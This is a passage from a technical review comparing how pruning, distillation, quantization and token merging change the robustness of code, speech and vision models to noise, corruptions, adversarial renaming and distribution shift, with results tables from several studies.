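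Pruning attention heads had a different effect under attack than on HANS. Removing 45% of them reduced clean accuracy by 3.6 points but slightly raised accuracy under attack. Further training reversed both effects, and adding distillation to that training restored the model almost completely. BERT-of-Theseus, which is trained by gradually replacing the teacher's layers with more compact substitutes, withstood the attack about as well as the original model. The truncated model, which also has six layers, did worst. How the model was reduced to six layers affected its robustness to the attack more than the removal of the other six did.

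### Renamed variables in compressed code models

Stronger evidence that compression helps attackers comes from models that analyze computer programs. In *Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness*, Awal, Rochan and Roy (2025) compressed three such models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, for tasks including detecting security flaws and recognizing when two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection). Four attacks renamed variables and functions until the model gave a wrong answer. Renaming doesn't change what a program does, so the correct answer stays the same.

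For pruning and quantization, the researchers chose the strongest compression that reduced clean accuracy by no more than 5%. For CodeBERT, this meant setting 40% to 45% of the weights to zero. The distilled version was 22 megabytes, compared with 476 for the original, but had the same clean accuracy of 96% for clone detection and 98% for flaw detection.

Distillation made CodeBERT much more vulnerable to attack. In clone detection, the ALERT attack succeeded on 15.9% of the examples that the original model had classified correctly, compared with 97.1% for the distilled model. In flaw detection, ALERT's success rate rose from 7.6% to 56.9%. Another attack, BeamAttack, gave almost the same results. Pruning did less damage, but still raised ALERT's success rate in flaw detection from 7.6% to 17.7% for CodeBERT, from 7.6% to 15.7% for CodeGPT, and from 10.9% to 23.0% for PLBART.

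Awal and colleagues report that, across all tasks and attacks, the compressed model beat its original in 12% of comparisons for pruning, 22% for quantization and none for distillation. These percentages are uncertain because the paper gives inconsistent success rates for the same uncompressed CodeBERT under two of the four attacks (34.1% in one place and 24.1% in another, for instance), and two sets of figures for the pruned version in clone detection. These discrepancies don't affect the ALERT numbers above, and they are far too small to explain the gap for the distilled model.

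The gap doesn't show that distillation is worse than pruning, because the distilled CodeBERT was compressed far more. It is a twentieth of the original's size, while the pruned one keeps more than half the weights and all the layers. A distilled model with half of CodeBERT's parameters might have done much better.

One of the attacks, WIR-Random, finds the variable names that most affect the model's output and replaces them with names picked at random. It succeeded on 95.7% of the clone-detection examples for the distilled model, about as often as the attacks that select each new name carefully. That suggests some quite ordinary renamings would also cause the model to make errors. But WIR-Random still targets the most influential names, whereas a proper noise test would rename variables at random and count the errors once.

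### A pruned code generator that recovered

Researchers usually retrain larger models after pruning them. In *Less is More*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) pruned and retrained CodeQwen-1.5, a model that writes programs from a description, and two of its variants. Their method, Flab-Pruner, cuts the model from 7.3 to 5.7 billion parameters in three steps. It first removes vocabulary entries that don't occur in a large sample of code, which leaves 17,176 of the original 92,416. It then removes four layers and, finally, 256 units from the feed-forward part of each remaining layer.

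The program removes layers one at a time. At each step, it tries leaving out each remaining layer and removes the one whose absence least changes the model's output probabilities on problems that the original model solves correctly. The further training uses the original model's solution to a problem if it passes the tests, and a reference solution otherwise. The whole process takes about six hours on a single graphics card.

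Yang and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on four perturbed versions of it. The table gives the percentage of problems that CodeQwen solved.

| Version of HumanEval | Original | Pruned | Pruned, then further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 77.4 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Function names altered | 75.6 | 75.0 | 77.4 |
| Descriptions reworded | 64.6 | 61.0 | 65.9 |
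| Layout changed | 86.0 | 78.7 | 82.3 |
| Code syntax changed | 86.6 | 77.4 | 81.1 |

The second row is the closest to typing errors, because some of the alterations change single characters in a function's name. Pruning does no extra harm here, since the pruned model trails the original by 2.4 points on undisturbed problems and by only 0.6 on altered names. Across both kinds of disturbed text (names and descriptions), all three models, and the versions before and after further training, the excess loss ranges from −2.4 to +2.4 points. This is a difference of at most four problems out of 164 in either direction, which could easily be due to chance.

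The last two rows look worse for the pruned models. After further training, all three match or beat their originals on undisturbed problems, but they trail by 1.8 to 4.3 points when the layout changes and by 5.5 to 6.1 points when the syntax changes. This may be fragility. However, eight of the nine models (three originals, three pruned, and three pruned and trained further) score higher on both of these versions than on the undisturbed problems, probably because the prompt already contains part of the solution. Without scores on the same partial solutions before the changes, we can't tell whether the pruned models are worse at handling the changes or just at completing half-written programs.

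Further training can also hide what a model lost in pruning. Yang and colleagues used a second benchmark whose problems are rewritten so that their meaning changes. This tests distribution shift rather than noise. On problems that combine two earlier ones, CodeQwen's score fell from 27% to 23% after pruning, and then to 18% after the training that had restored its HumanEval score. On problems made deliberately harder, its score fell from 37% to 31% and then to 30%. Each set has only 100 problems, so any single difference is uncertain, but on the harder problems all three models remained four to seven points below their originals after training. The original models received no extra training, so the retrained models look better on familiar problems than they would in an equal comparison.

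Removing vocabulary entries is worth testing separately on misspelled text. The tokens that make up a misspelled word may not appear in a sample of clean code, in which case the pruned model would need more and shorter tokens for that word. On clean HumanEval problems, removing the entries did not lower CodeQwen's score.

### Distil-Whisper and background noise

One test for speech uses real noise levels. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, has an encoder that turns sound into a series of vectors and a decoder that generates the transcript from them one token at a time. The largest version has 32 layers in each part and about 1.55 billion parameters in total.

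Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, built a student model that keeps Whisper's whole encoder but only the first and last layers of its decoder. They froze the encoder and trained the two decoder layers on about 21,000 hours of speech to reproduce Whisper's transcripts and its probabilities for each next token. The student has 756 million parameters, 51% fewer than Whisper, and runs 5.8 times as fast.

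Whisper's transcripts contain mistakes, including passages that nobody spoke. Gandhi and colleagues compared each one with the human transcript and discarded it if the word error rate exceeded 10%. (The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.) In a shorter trial run, this lowered the student's error rate on unfamiliar kinds of recordings from 9.1% to 7.4%. Removing only the worst 6% of the transcripts gave nearly all of that improvement.

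For the noise test, they added either white noise or the sounds of a busy pub to LibriSpeech, a collection of clearly recorded audiobooks. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the speech relative to that of the noise. At 40 decibels, the speech is 10,000 times as powerful as the noise, and at 10 decibels only ten times.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, many of the other models tested made fewer errors than the students, including Whisper and several recognizers trained on LibriSpeech. As the noise grew louder, the students' error rates rose more slowly than those of the LibriSpeech models and approached Whisper's, especially in pub noise below 10 decibels. On the undisturbed recordings, the larger student's error rate is 3.6% and its teacher's is 3.2%. Because this gap is small and does not widen in loud noise, there is no sign that distillation made the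 students more sensitive to noise.

Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to the shared encoder, which gives the student's decoder the same representation of the noisy audio as the teacher's. The explanation is plausible, but they tested the models on unusually clear speech with simulated noise added.

Their other results include those on CHiME-4, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud in noisy places such as buses and cafés. The table compares error rates on CHiME-4 and unaltered LibriSpeech for the two students and five sizes of OpenAI's Whisper.

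| Model | Parameters (millions) | LibriSpeech | CHiME-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 1,550 | 3.2% | 11.8% |
| Whisper medium | 769 | 3.1% | 12.7% |
| Distilled from large | 756 | 3.6% | 14.0% |
| Distilled from medium | 394 | 3.9% | 15.1% |
| Whisper small | 244 | 3.3% | 15.7% |
| Whisper base | 74 | 4.4% | 24.1% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 | 5.9% | 32.7% |

Here the larger student is 2.2 points behind its teacher, compared with 0.4 on LibriSpeech, an excess loss of 1.8 points. The gap may come from training data that covered some kinds of recordings better than others, and noise may not be the reason. The student is also 2.1 points behind on FLEURS, which contains recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences, but slightly ahead of the teacher on a set of financial meetings.

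Whisper medium has a lower error rate on CHiME-4 than the model distilled from Whisper large, 12.7% against 14.0%, with nearly the same number of parameters. The distilled model is about four times as fast because almost all its layers are in the encoder, which runs once per recording segment, while the decoder runs for every token. Whisper tiny's error rate is only 2.7 points higher than the large version's on LibriSpeech, but 20.9 points higher on CHiME-4.

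Distillation also reduced Whisper's tendency to repeat itself or invent text in long recordings with pauses. The student added fewer words that nobody had said than the teacher did (2.1% of the total, compared with 3.3%), but it confused one word with another more often (5.3%, compared with 3.9%). Their overall error rates were almost the same, 11.6% for the student and 11.7% for the teacher.

### Which parameters can go

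The number of parameters removed is a poor guide to how much pruning damages a model. Yang and colleagues compared Flab-Pruner with five other methods that each removed about 20% of CodeQwen. Before any further training, Flab-Pruner's version solved 75% of the HumanEval problems. The best of the others solved 43%, and two solved none. These scores are for prompts without added noise, but robustness to noise can't be meaningfully measured in a model that already fails on clean prompts.

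The speech experiments allow a comparison inside a single model. Gandhi and colleagues trained students with different numbers of layers for a shorter time and measured their error rates on unfamiliar collections of speech:

| Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Parameters (millions) | Error rate, familiar collections | Error rate, unfamiliar collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 (the teacher) | 1,543 | 12.8% | 5.3% |
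| 32 | 16 | 1,124 | 11.3% | 5.4% |
| 32 | 8 | 914 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| 32 | 4 | 809 | 12.0% | 6.5% |
| 32 | 2 | 756 | 12.6% | 7.4% |
| 16 | 2 | 441 | 16.0% | 10.5% |

Removing half the decoder's layers cuts 419 million parameters and raises the error rate on unfamiliar datasets by 0.1 points. Removing another 14 decoder layers cuts 368 million more and raises the error rate by a further 2.0 points. Halving the encoder cuts only 315 million parameters but raises the error rate by 3.1 points. Accuracy evidently depends less on most of the decoder's layers than on the encoder's. Gandhi and colleagues cite earlier attempts to shrink encoder-only speech models, which raised the error rate on LibriSpeech by about 7 points.

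This limits how small such a student can be, because about 630 million of its 756 million parameters are in the encoder. Making the model much smaller would require cutting the encoder, which processes the sound.

The amount of training speech also matters. When the student with two decoder layers was distilled on 435 hours of speech instead of the full set, its error rate was 4.5 points higher on familiar collections and 6.4 points higher on unfamiliar ones. A test on familiar recordings therefore understates the harm of distilling on too little speech. DistilBERT and MiniLM learned from plenty of general text, but Du and colleagues then trained them on one narrow data set per task, which may partly explain why they did so much worse than the speech models on unfamiliar examples.

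It is less clear whether a smaller encoder would make the student more fragile to noise or just less accurate. Halving the encoder raised the error rate by about as much on familiar collections (3.4 points) as on unfamiliar ones, which suggests a general loss of quality, but both figures are for speech without added noise. If the shared encoder protects the student in a noisy pub, a student with half the encoder should fall further behind Whisper as the noise gets louder. Repeating the pub test on that student would show whether it does.

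## Do pruning and token reduction make vision models more fragile?

Heavy pruning can make a vision Transformer lose more accuracy on corrupted images than on clean ones. Token reduction, which removes no parameters, has less predictable effects. One method works well on corrupted images, and another fails on all images once it merges too many tokens. Several methods reduce one large model's accuracy by less than a point on clean images but by more than five points on corrupted ones.

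In *When Token Compression Breaks*, Nguyen and Cheung (2026) compared pruning and token reduction on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road or person. They started with DeiT-B, which has about 86 million parameters, and added a small decoder that labels the pixels. They tested it on ADE20K, which contains varied scenes, and Cityscapes, which contains city streets. For the noise test, they applied 16 types of noise, blur, weather and digital artifacts at five severities, producing 80 altered versions of each test image.

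The score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels the model correctly labels as that class by the number with that label in the model's output, the correct labels, or both. It then averages the results over all classes. If a road covers 100 pixels and the model marks 100 pixels as road, 80 of them correctly, the road class scores 80 / 120, or 67%.

### How pruning and token merging save computation

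The pruning method, NViT, removes attention heads, feed-forward units and entries of the token vectors. It uses the curvature of the training error to estimate how much removing each group of weights would raise the error, and balances this against the time saved. NViT keeps all the tokens, so cutting the computation to a quarter should remove roughly three-quarters of the encoder's parameters.

The other methods merge tokens and leave the weights alone. ToMe does this in every layer. Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-and-Merge*, who build on ToMe, set out the steps. ToMe divides the tokens into two sets and links each token in the first set to the most similar one in the second, judging similarity by their keys. It then merges the *r* most similar pairs. If tokens *i* and *j* already stand for *s_i* and *s_j* patches, the merged token is their weighted average:

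x_merged = (s_i x_i + s_j x_j) / (s_i + s_j)

Later layers add log *s* to a token's attention score, where *s* is the number of patches the token represents, so a token that replaces four patches counts as much as four identical tokens would.

CTS merges patches once, in the first layer, and only if they are neighbors that seem to belong to the same class. ALGM merges neighboring tokens in the first layer, then similar tokens from anywhere in the image in the fifth layer. The number it merges depends on the image. After the decoder, all three methods spread the results back over the original grid of patches.

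Nguyen and Cheung trained every version with the same recipe and kept the merging switched on during training.

### Results at equal computation

Mild compression here cuts computation by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9, and aggressive compression cuts it by a factor of 3.4 to 3.8. Excess loss is again the points lost on corrupted images minus the points lost on clean ones.

| Version | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, corrupted | Excess loss | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | Excess loss |
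|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.2 | 35.6 | | 78.3 | 63.3 | |
| NViT, mild | 47.9 | 36.3 | 0.0 | 78.1 | 61.8 | 1.4 |
| ToMe, mild | 46.9 | 35.4 | −0.1 | 77.4 | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| CTS, mild | 46.0 | 34.8 | −0.4 | 78.2 | 63.1 | 0.1 |
| ALGM, mild | 46.9 | 34.6 | 0.6 | 78.0 | 61.7 | 1.3 |
| NViT, aggressive | 45.3 | 32.9 | 0.8 | 76.8 | 58.8 | 3.0 |
| ToMe, aggressive | 23.9 | 16.9 | −4.6 | 64.5 | 50.6 | −1.1 |
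| CTS, aggressive | 42.2 | 32.7 | −2.2 | 73.8 | 61.0 | −2.2 |
| ALGM, aggressive | 42.9 | 30.2 | 1.0 | 73.2 | 57.2 | 1.0 |

On Cityscapes, the strongly pruned model loses 1.5 points on clean images and 4.5 on corrupted ones. A test on clean images alone would miss two-thirds of that 4.5-point loss. The gap between the two losses grows with pruning, from 1.4 points with mild pruning to 1.5 with moderate and 3.0 with strong pruning. On ADE20K, the gap stays between −0.4 and 0.8 points. Nguyen and Cheung don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of less than a point may be chance, and ADE20K offers little evidence that pruning makes the model fragile.

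Aggressive ToMe on ADE20K loses about half of the original model's score on clean images and slightly more than half on corrupted ones, so most of the loss is not due to noise. Corruption lowers its score by fewer points than the original's, which makes its excess loss negative, but by a larger percentage (30% against 25%). The two measures disagree because the clean scores are so far apart.

CTS is the exception among the aggressive versions. Its relative drop is smaller than the original's on both collections, and its excess loss is negative, so the two measures agree. Nguyen and Cheung conclude that pruning is more stable than token merging at high compression, which holds for clean images. On corrupted Cityscapes images, however, CTS beats pruning at every compression level (61.0 against 58.8 at the aggressive level), and on corrupted ADE20K images the two aggressive versions are almost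 equal.

Merging tokens may help by averaging out noise, as spare features do. CTS merges neighboring patches before the first layer spreads the noise to other tokens, so it should help more against grainy noise than against fog. Nguyen and Cheung average over all 16 corruptions, so their scores don't show whether it does.

They also measured speed on a desktop graphics card, where pruning does worse. The strongly pruned model needs 3.8 times less computation than the original but runs only 2.4 times as fast, probably in part because it still passes the full grid of tokens to the decoder. They had to cut computation by a factor of 7.6 to make a pruned model 3.7 times as fast, and its ADE20K scores fell to 41.0 on clean images and 26.9 on corrupted ones.

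ToMe at the moderate level has the same clean score as the pruned model, 41.0, but scores 30.2 on corrupted images, which is 3.4 points higher. The pruned model is therefore more fragile, but it is also faster than this version of ToMe, which runs at 2.6 times the original speed.

To explain why merging breaks down, Nguyen and Cheung measured how many independent directions the encoder's output uses. This number fell as merging increased, most of all for ToMe, and stayed stable for NViT. Part of the fall is unavoidable because merging leaves fewer distinct tokens. A 512-by-512-pixel crop has 1,024 patches, but if merging leaves 250 tokens that are then copied back over the grid, the output can use at most 250 directions. They measured only clean images, so the result is evidence about the collapse in general, not about fragility to noise.

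### Pruning first, then merging

Both methods do little harm when they save little computation, so Nguyen and Cheung combined them in a method called prune-then-merge. They take a moderately pruned NViT model and train it for segmentation while ToMe merges a moderate number of tokens. The reductions multiply, so two reductions by a factor of 1.9 cut the computation by a factor of 3.6, without using either method at a level where its losses grow quickly.

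| Aggressive compression | ADE20K, clean | ADE20K, corrupted | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone (NViT) | 45.3 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 58.8 |
| Best merging method for each column | 42.9 | 32.7 | 73.8 | 61.0 |
| Prune-then-merge | 45.7 | 34.3 | 77.5 | 60.7 |

The combination beats pruning alone by 0.4 to 0.8 points on clean images and by 1.5 to 2.0 on corrupted ones, so it helps more under corruption. Its excess loss over the original model is about zero on ADE20K but still 1.8 points on Cityscapes, where CTS alone does slightly better on the corrupted images.

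The advantage of combining pruning with merging is clearer at equal speed. A prune-then-merge model that runs 3.7 times as fast as the original scores 45.2 on clean ADE20K images and 33.9 on corrupted ones. An equally fast model made by pruning alone scores 4.2 points lower on the clean images and 7.1 points lower on the corrupted ones. At moderate compression, however, the combination does not help on corrupted Cityscapes images, where it scores 60.7 and pruning alone scores 61.0.

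### Token reduction without retraining

Yang (2026), in *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses*, tested four methods for speeding up a trained model without retraining it (ToMe, ToFu, PiToMe and MCTF) on image classification. All four choose which tokens to remove by comparing them in pairs, and their accuracy drops suddenly as more tokens are removed. On the 24-layer ViT-Large, increasing the number of tokens removed per layer from 9 to 11 lowered each method's accuracy by at least 23 points.

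Yang attributes the collapse to feedback between layers. A bad merge distorts a token, and the next layer chooses its merges by comparing tokens that are already distorted. Suppose that the error rate of merging starts at ε₀ and rises by α for every unit of accumulated distortion, that each layer removes *r* tokens, and that each error does damage δ. The distortion after *l* layers is then

Δ = (ε₀ / α)(βˡ − 1), where β = 1 + αrδ

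If β is 1.1, a 24-layer model accumulates about four times as much distortion as a 12-layer one. Deeper models should therefore collapse at a smaller *r*, roughly in inverse proportion to their number of layers. Yang found this pattern in seven models, although the models have only three different depths.

Noise also changes which tokens merge. Yang ranked all pairs of tokens in an image by similarity, before and after adding heavy random noise. In DeiT-3 Base, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 in the first layers and 0.27 in the last. Even so, the methods collapsed at about the same *r* on ordinary photographs as on sketches and other unusual images. This collapse seems to depend on how many tokens a method removes and how deep the model is, and much less on the kind of input.

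Yang's own method, CATIS, scores each token separately, using its distance from the average token and the attention it receives from the class token, an extra token whose vector the model uses for its final answer. CATIS protects high-scoring tokens, deletes some of the lowest-scoring ones, and merges tokens from the middle group. The table shows how many points several models lose on clean images and on ImageNet-C.

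| Model and method | Computation saved | Loss, clean | Loss, ImageNet-C | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, ToMe | 41% | 3.0 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| ViT-Base, ToMe | 41% | 2.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 |
| ViT-Large, ToMe | 63% | 40.5 | 26.7 | −13.8 |
| ViT-Large, CATIS | 63% | 2.6 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| DINOv3, ToMe | 40% | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| DINOv3, ToFu | 40% | 1.1 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| DINOv3, CATIS | 40% | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.0 |

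DINOv3, a large model pretrained without labels, is the clearest example of fragility that clean accuracy doesn't reveal. ToMe lowers its accuracy by 0.6 points on clean images and 5.6 on corrupted ones. CATIS retains 96.9% of ViT-Large's clean accuracy but loses 8.1 points on ImageNet-C. Yang's summary score for shifted data falls by only 0.4 points in that case, but that score averages three sets of difficult photographs, artworks and sketches and excludes ImageNet-C.

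The two smaller models lose no more percentage points on corrupted images than on clean ones, partly because their accuracy on corrupted images is already low. ViT-Small scores only 20.3% on ImageNet-C before any reduction. In relative terms, ToMe reduces its clean accuracy by 4% and its corrupted accuracy by 7%. Yang's ImageNet-C scores are generally low. DeiT-3 Base scores 41%, whereas Tian and colleagues measured 62% for the older DeiT-B, so comparisons within Yang's study are safer than comparisons with other work.

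Vatsal and colleagues tested Prune-and-Merge ViT, another method that needs no retraining. Unlike prune-then-merge, it prunes tokens instead of weights, so the model keeps all its parameters. After the attention step in layers 3, 6 and 9, it keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the class token, fuses the rest into one, and then merges similar pairs as ToMe does. The keep rate applies at each of these layers, so at a rate of 0.25, an image of 196 patches shrinks to about 49 tokens, then 12, then 3.

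They rotated, recolored or mirrored images from 100 ImageNet classes and counted how often the model's answer changed:

| Model and change to the image | No reduction | Keep rate 0.9 | Keep rate 0.5 | Keep rate 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, recolored | 4.2% | 5.0% | 13.9% | 45.2% |
| ViT-Tiny, rotated | 18.6% | 19.0% | 29.0% | 60.9% |
| ViT-Base, recolored | 1.3% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 35.5% |
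| ViT-Base, rotated | 4.7% | 4.6% | 9.4% | 45.3% |

Vatsal and colleagues say their method keeps predictions stable. Their results support this at a keep rate of 0.9 but not at 0.25. At 0.5, ViT-Base loses only 1.9 points of clean accuracy, but recoloring changes its answer four times as often as before token reduction. The same keep rate harms the smaller model more, so reducing tokens may be riskier in models that are already small.

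The number of changed answers overstates the harm to the user, because some of those answers were already wrong. At a keep rate of 0.25, ViT-Base's relative drop in accuracy under these image changes is only 4.5 percentage points larger than the unreduced model's. None of the three changes adds noise, so the results concern stability under harmless image variation.

### Attacks on compressed vision Transformers

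In *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022) attacked DeiT models and several compressed versions of them. Their "pruning" is also token pruning, in which a small added network scores the tokens and drops the least important ones. This cuts the computation for one image from 4.6 billion operations to as little as 1.9 billion but doesn't make the model smaller.

The attack on most models was a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on most images when added to them. The token-pruned models were more sensitive to such attacks than the original model. Patterns computed on the original worked less well on the pruned models as these dropped more tokens, but that offers little protection if an attacker can obtain the pruned model and compute a new pattern on it.

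Vision models modified so that several layers share one set of weights, with small adjustments per layer, resisted attacks better than the originals. Removing parameters therefore need not make a model easier to attack, though it is unclear how many were removed here. Parekh and colleagues say that the largest model shrank from 86 million to 9 million parameters, but the file sizes they list fall only by about half, from 331 to 169 megabytes. The weight-sharing models also learned from a larger teacher model, which may have contributed to their robustness.

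Parekh and colleagues couldn't compute gradients for their 8-bit models, so they rotated and shifted the images or added more and more random noise until the model made a mistake. The 8-bit models were more vulnerable than the originals. The two noise tests mainly search for the amount of noise that causes a mistake and don't design a harmful pattern, so they resemble the noise from a poor camera more than most attacks do.

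### Evidence from convolutional networks

Much of the older research on compression and robustness used convolutional networks. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner, 2023) reviewed studies of attacks on such networks and found that some pruned networks were easier to attack than the originals, while others were harder. Both studies that found an improvement retrained their networks after pruning, and neither used PGD, a standard strong attack, so the improvement might not hold against stronger attacks.

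The review also describes one study of everyday corruptions, in which Varghese and colleagues pruned and quantized DeepLabv3+, a convolutional segmentation network, and tested it on Cityscapes and other images. The compressed network was more robust than the original, whereas Nguyen and Cheung found the opposite for their pruned Transformer on Cityscapes. The effect of pruning evidently doesn't depend on the task alone.

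Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024) directly compared pruning, distillation and quantization in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*. They used ResNets, which are convolutional, and Office-31, a set of 4,110 pictures of 31 kinds of office objects taken from Amazon product pages, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. They trained each network on pictures from one source and tested it on pictures from the other two. This distribution shift includes noise, because the webcam pictures are grainy and have distorted colors.

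| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, familiar source | Accuracy, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 92.6% | 76.6% |
| ResNet-50, pruned | 11.2 | 89.3% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 distilled from ResNet-50 | 11.2 | 93.2% | 68.6% |
| ResNet-18, trained normally | 11.2 | 91.0% | 68.8% |

Pruning lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.3 points on familiar pictures and by 14.9 points on unfamiliar ones. The distilled network is slightly more accurate than its teacher on familiar pictures but 8.1 points less accurate on unfamiliar ones, where it does no better than an ordinary ResNet-18. Storing the weights and intermediate results at 8 bits lowers accuracy on unfamiliar pictures by only about 1.2 points on average across five ResNets.

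Pruning a large network very heavily gave the worst results. When Shen and colleagues reduced ResNet-18 to 4.5 million parameters, it classified 66.2% of unfamiliar pictures correctly. ResNet-152 had to lose 92% of its parameters to reach the same size, and it classified only 20.1% correctly.

Differences in pretraining may explain the gap between pruning and distillation as much as the methods themselves do. The distilled networks started from a ResNet-18 with its ImageNet training intact, while the pruned networks had lost part of that training and were retrained on at most about 2,600 office pictures. The scores for familiar pictures are also imprecise, since the test set for the SLR camera contains only about 50.

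The distilled ResNet-18 coped worse than its teacher, ResNet-50, with a new camera, but it was more accurate under attack. Strong attacks reduced average accuracy to 22.2% for ResNet-50 and 16.8% for its pruned version, while the distilled network kept 65.9%. Part of that advantage may come from attacks that failed because they lacked a useful gradient. Under an attack that adds random black and white pixels and needs no gradients, the distilled network scored 49.1% and its teacher 42.4%.

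These results carry over only partly to Transformers. The large excess loss from pruning is in the same direction as the NViT results on Cityscapes, but its size probably doesn't transfer, because Shen and colleagues ranked filters by weight magnitude and retrained on very little data. The advantage of distillation over pruning doesn't transfer reliably either. For BERT, Du and colleagues found that the pruned model did better than distilled models of about the same size on most of their shifted tests.

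## Does storing weights at lower precision make a model more fragile?

Storing weights at 8 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly, on both clean and noisy input. At 4 bits, a small vision Transformer can lose several times as many accuracy points on severely corrupted images as on clean ones. Language models show no clear extra loss when prompts contain typing errors or are reworded.

Because quantization saves memory without removing parameters, any extra fragility in a quantized model must come from lost precision.

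### How rounding can change an answer

A quantizer sets a step size *s* and stores each weight *w* as the whole number *q* nearest to *w*/*s*. The model then uses *s* × *q* in place of *w*. At 4 bits, *q* might range from −8 to 7.

A tiny classifier might have the weights 0.30, −0.71 and 0.04. It multiplies each weight by one of three input numbers, adds the results and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. Storing the weights at lower precision, in steps of 0.125, rounds them to 0.25, −0.75 and 0.

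| Input | Sum, original weights | Sum, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (4, 1, 2) | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Noisy (2.6, 1, 2) | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Input noise and rounding the weights can together change an answer that neither would change alone. Noise leaves more answers close to the decision boundary, where a small rounding error can flip them, sometimes from wrong to right.

The step size depends on the range of the weights. If all the weights lie between −1 and 1 except for one at 8, that one increases the 4-bit step size from 0.13 to 0.6 and leaves only about four values for the others. Many quantizers therefore give each small group of weights its own step size, and two "4-bit" models can differ a lot in accuracy.

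Weight-only quantization rounds just the stored weights. The model converts them back to a finer format before multiplying, so this saves memory but not arithmetic. Weight-and-activation quantization also rounds the intermediate results, or activations, which lets a chip calculate with small whole numbers. Activations depend on the input, so if engineers set the quantizer's range using clean samples, noise can produce values outside it, which the quantizer clips to the nearest limit.

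Post-training quantization needs at most a small data sample. Quantization-aware training needs the training data and much more computation, but it can adjust some weights to make up for rounding errors in others.

### A 4-bit vision Transformer on corrupted images

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026), in *Recti-Q*, rounded the weights of trained DeiT models to 4 bits and left the activations alone. Their method, HQQ, needs no sample data. They also trained a small add-on, called an adapter, to recover some of the lost accuracy. The table shows DeiT-small's accuracy on clean images and on four ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity. (Shot noise imitates the grain that appears when little light reaches a sensor.)

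| Images | Original | 4 bits | Loss | Excess loss | Recovered by adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.9% | 78.9% | 0.9 | | |
| Low contrast | 39.5% | 33.8% | 5.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.2% | 28.9% | 4.3 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Shot noise | 30.4% | 26.3% | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Impulse noise | 32.8% | 28.9% | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The clean scores are less than a point apart, so the choice of formula matters little. Under low contrast, the original loses 51% of its clean score and the 4-bit version loses 57%. ImageNet-C has 50,000 images for each corruption and severity, so each score has a sampling error of about 0.2 points. The extra loss on these four corruptions is too large to be explained by sampling error.

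The gap between the original and the quantized model is probably smaller for most other corruptions, since Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues describe these as the worst cases, selected from 15. It also narrows at lower severities. Their paper gives no average over all corruptions, so the figures show how bad the damage can get but not what a typical user would experience.

With fewer bits, the damage grows quickly. The next table averages the same four corruptions.

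| Bits per weight | Clean | Corrupted | Excess loss | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% | | 57% |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% | 3.6 | 63% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% | 15.7 | 84% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% | −41.5 | 95% |

Going from 4 bits to 3, the model loses 5.3 points on clean images and 17.4 on corrupted ones. At 2 bits, its excess loss is negative because the model has practically stopped working.

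The same paper includes a ResNet-50, which lost just 0.1 points on clean images and 0.15 under severe impulse noise. However, its convolutional layers apparently stayed at full precision, so this isn't a fair test of whether convolutional networks tolerate 4-bit weights better than Transformers. The ResNet-50 file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, which is about what rounding the final layer alone would save. DeiT-small shrank from 84.2 to 26.2 megabytes, also well short of the eightfold reduction expected if every weight were rounded to 4 bits.

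Another test used PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The models were trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth, which measures robustness to distribution shift rather than noise. Rounding left DeiT-small's accuracy on familiar styles at 96.4% but lowered its accuracy on sketches from 68.6% to 64.6%. This 4-point loss is again a selected example, the largest in the paper. The next largest is 1.4 points.

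### What the adapter repairs

DeiT-small's final layer multiplies a vector *u* of 384 features by a matrix *W* to produce a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The adapter adds a correction to these scores:

scores = *W* *u* + (α / *r*) *B* *A* *u*

The matrix *A* reduces the 384 features to *r* = 64 numbers, and *B* turns these into 1,000 corrections. With α = 16, the model adds a quarter of each correction. *B* starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which hold 64 × (384 + 1,000) = 88,576 numbers and add 0.34 megabytes to the file.

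For the corruption tests, the adapter trained for five passes over about 64,000 uncorrupted images, 5% of ImageNet's training set. The training objective rewards correct labels and can also reward agreement with the full-precision model's probabilities, though the method works without that model.

The adapter recovered almost half of the loss under low contrast but only 7% to 10% under the three kinds of noise, which most resemble the grain of a cheap camera. The adapter works only on the final features, so it can't restore details that earlier layers have lost.

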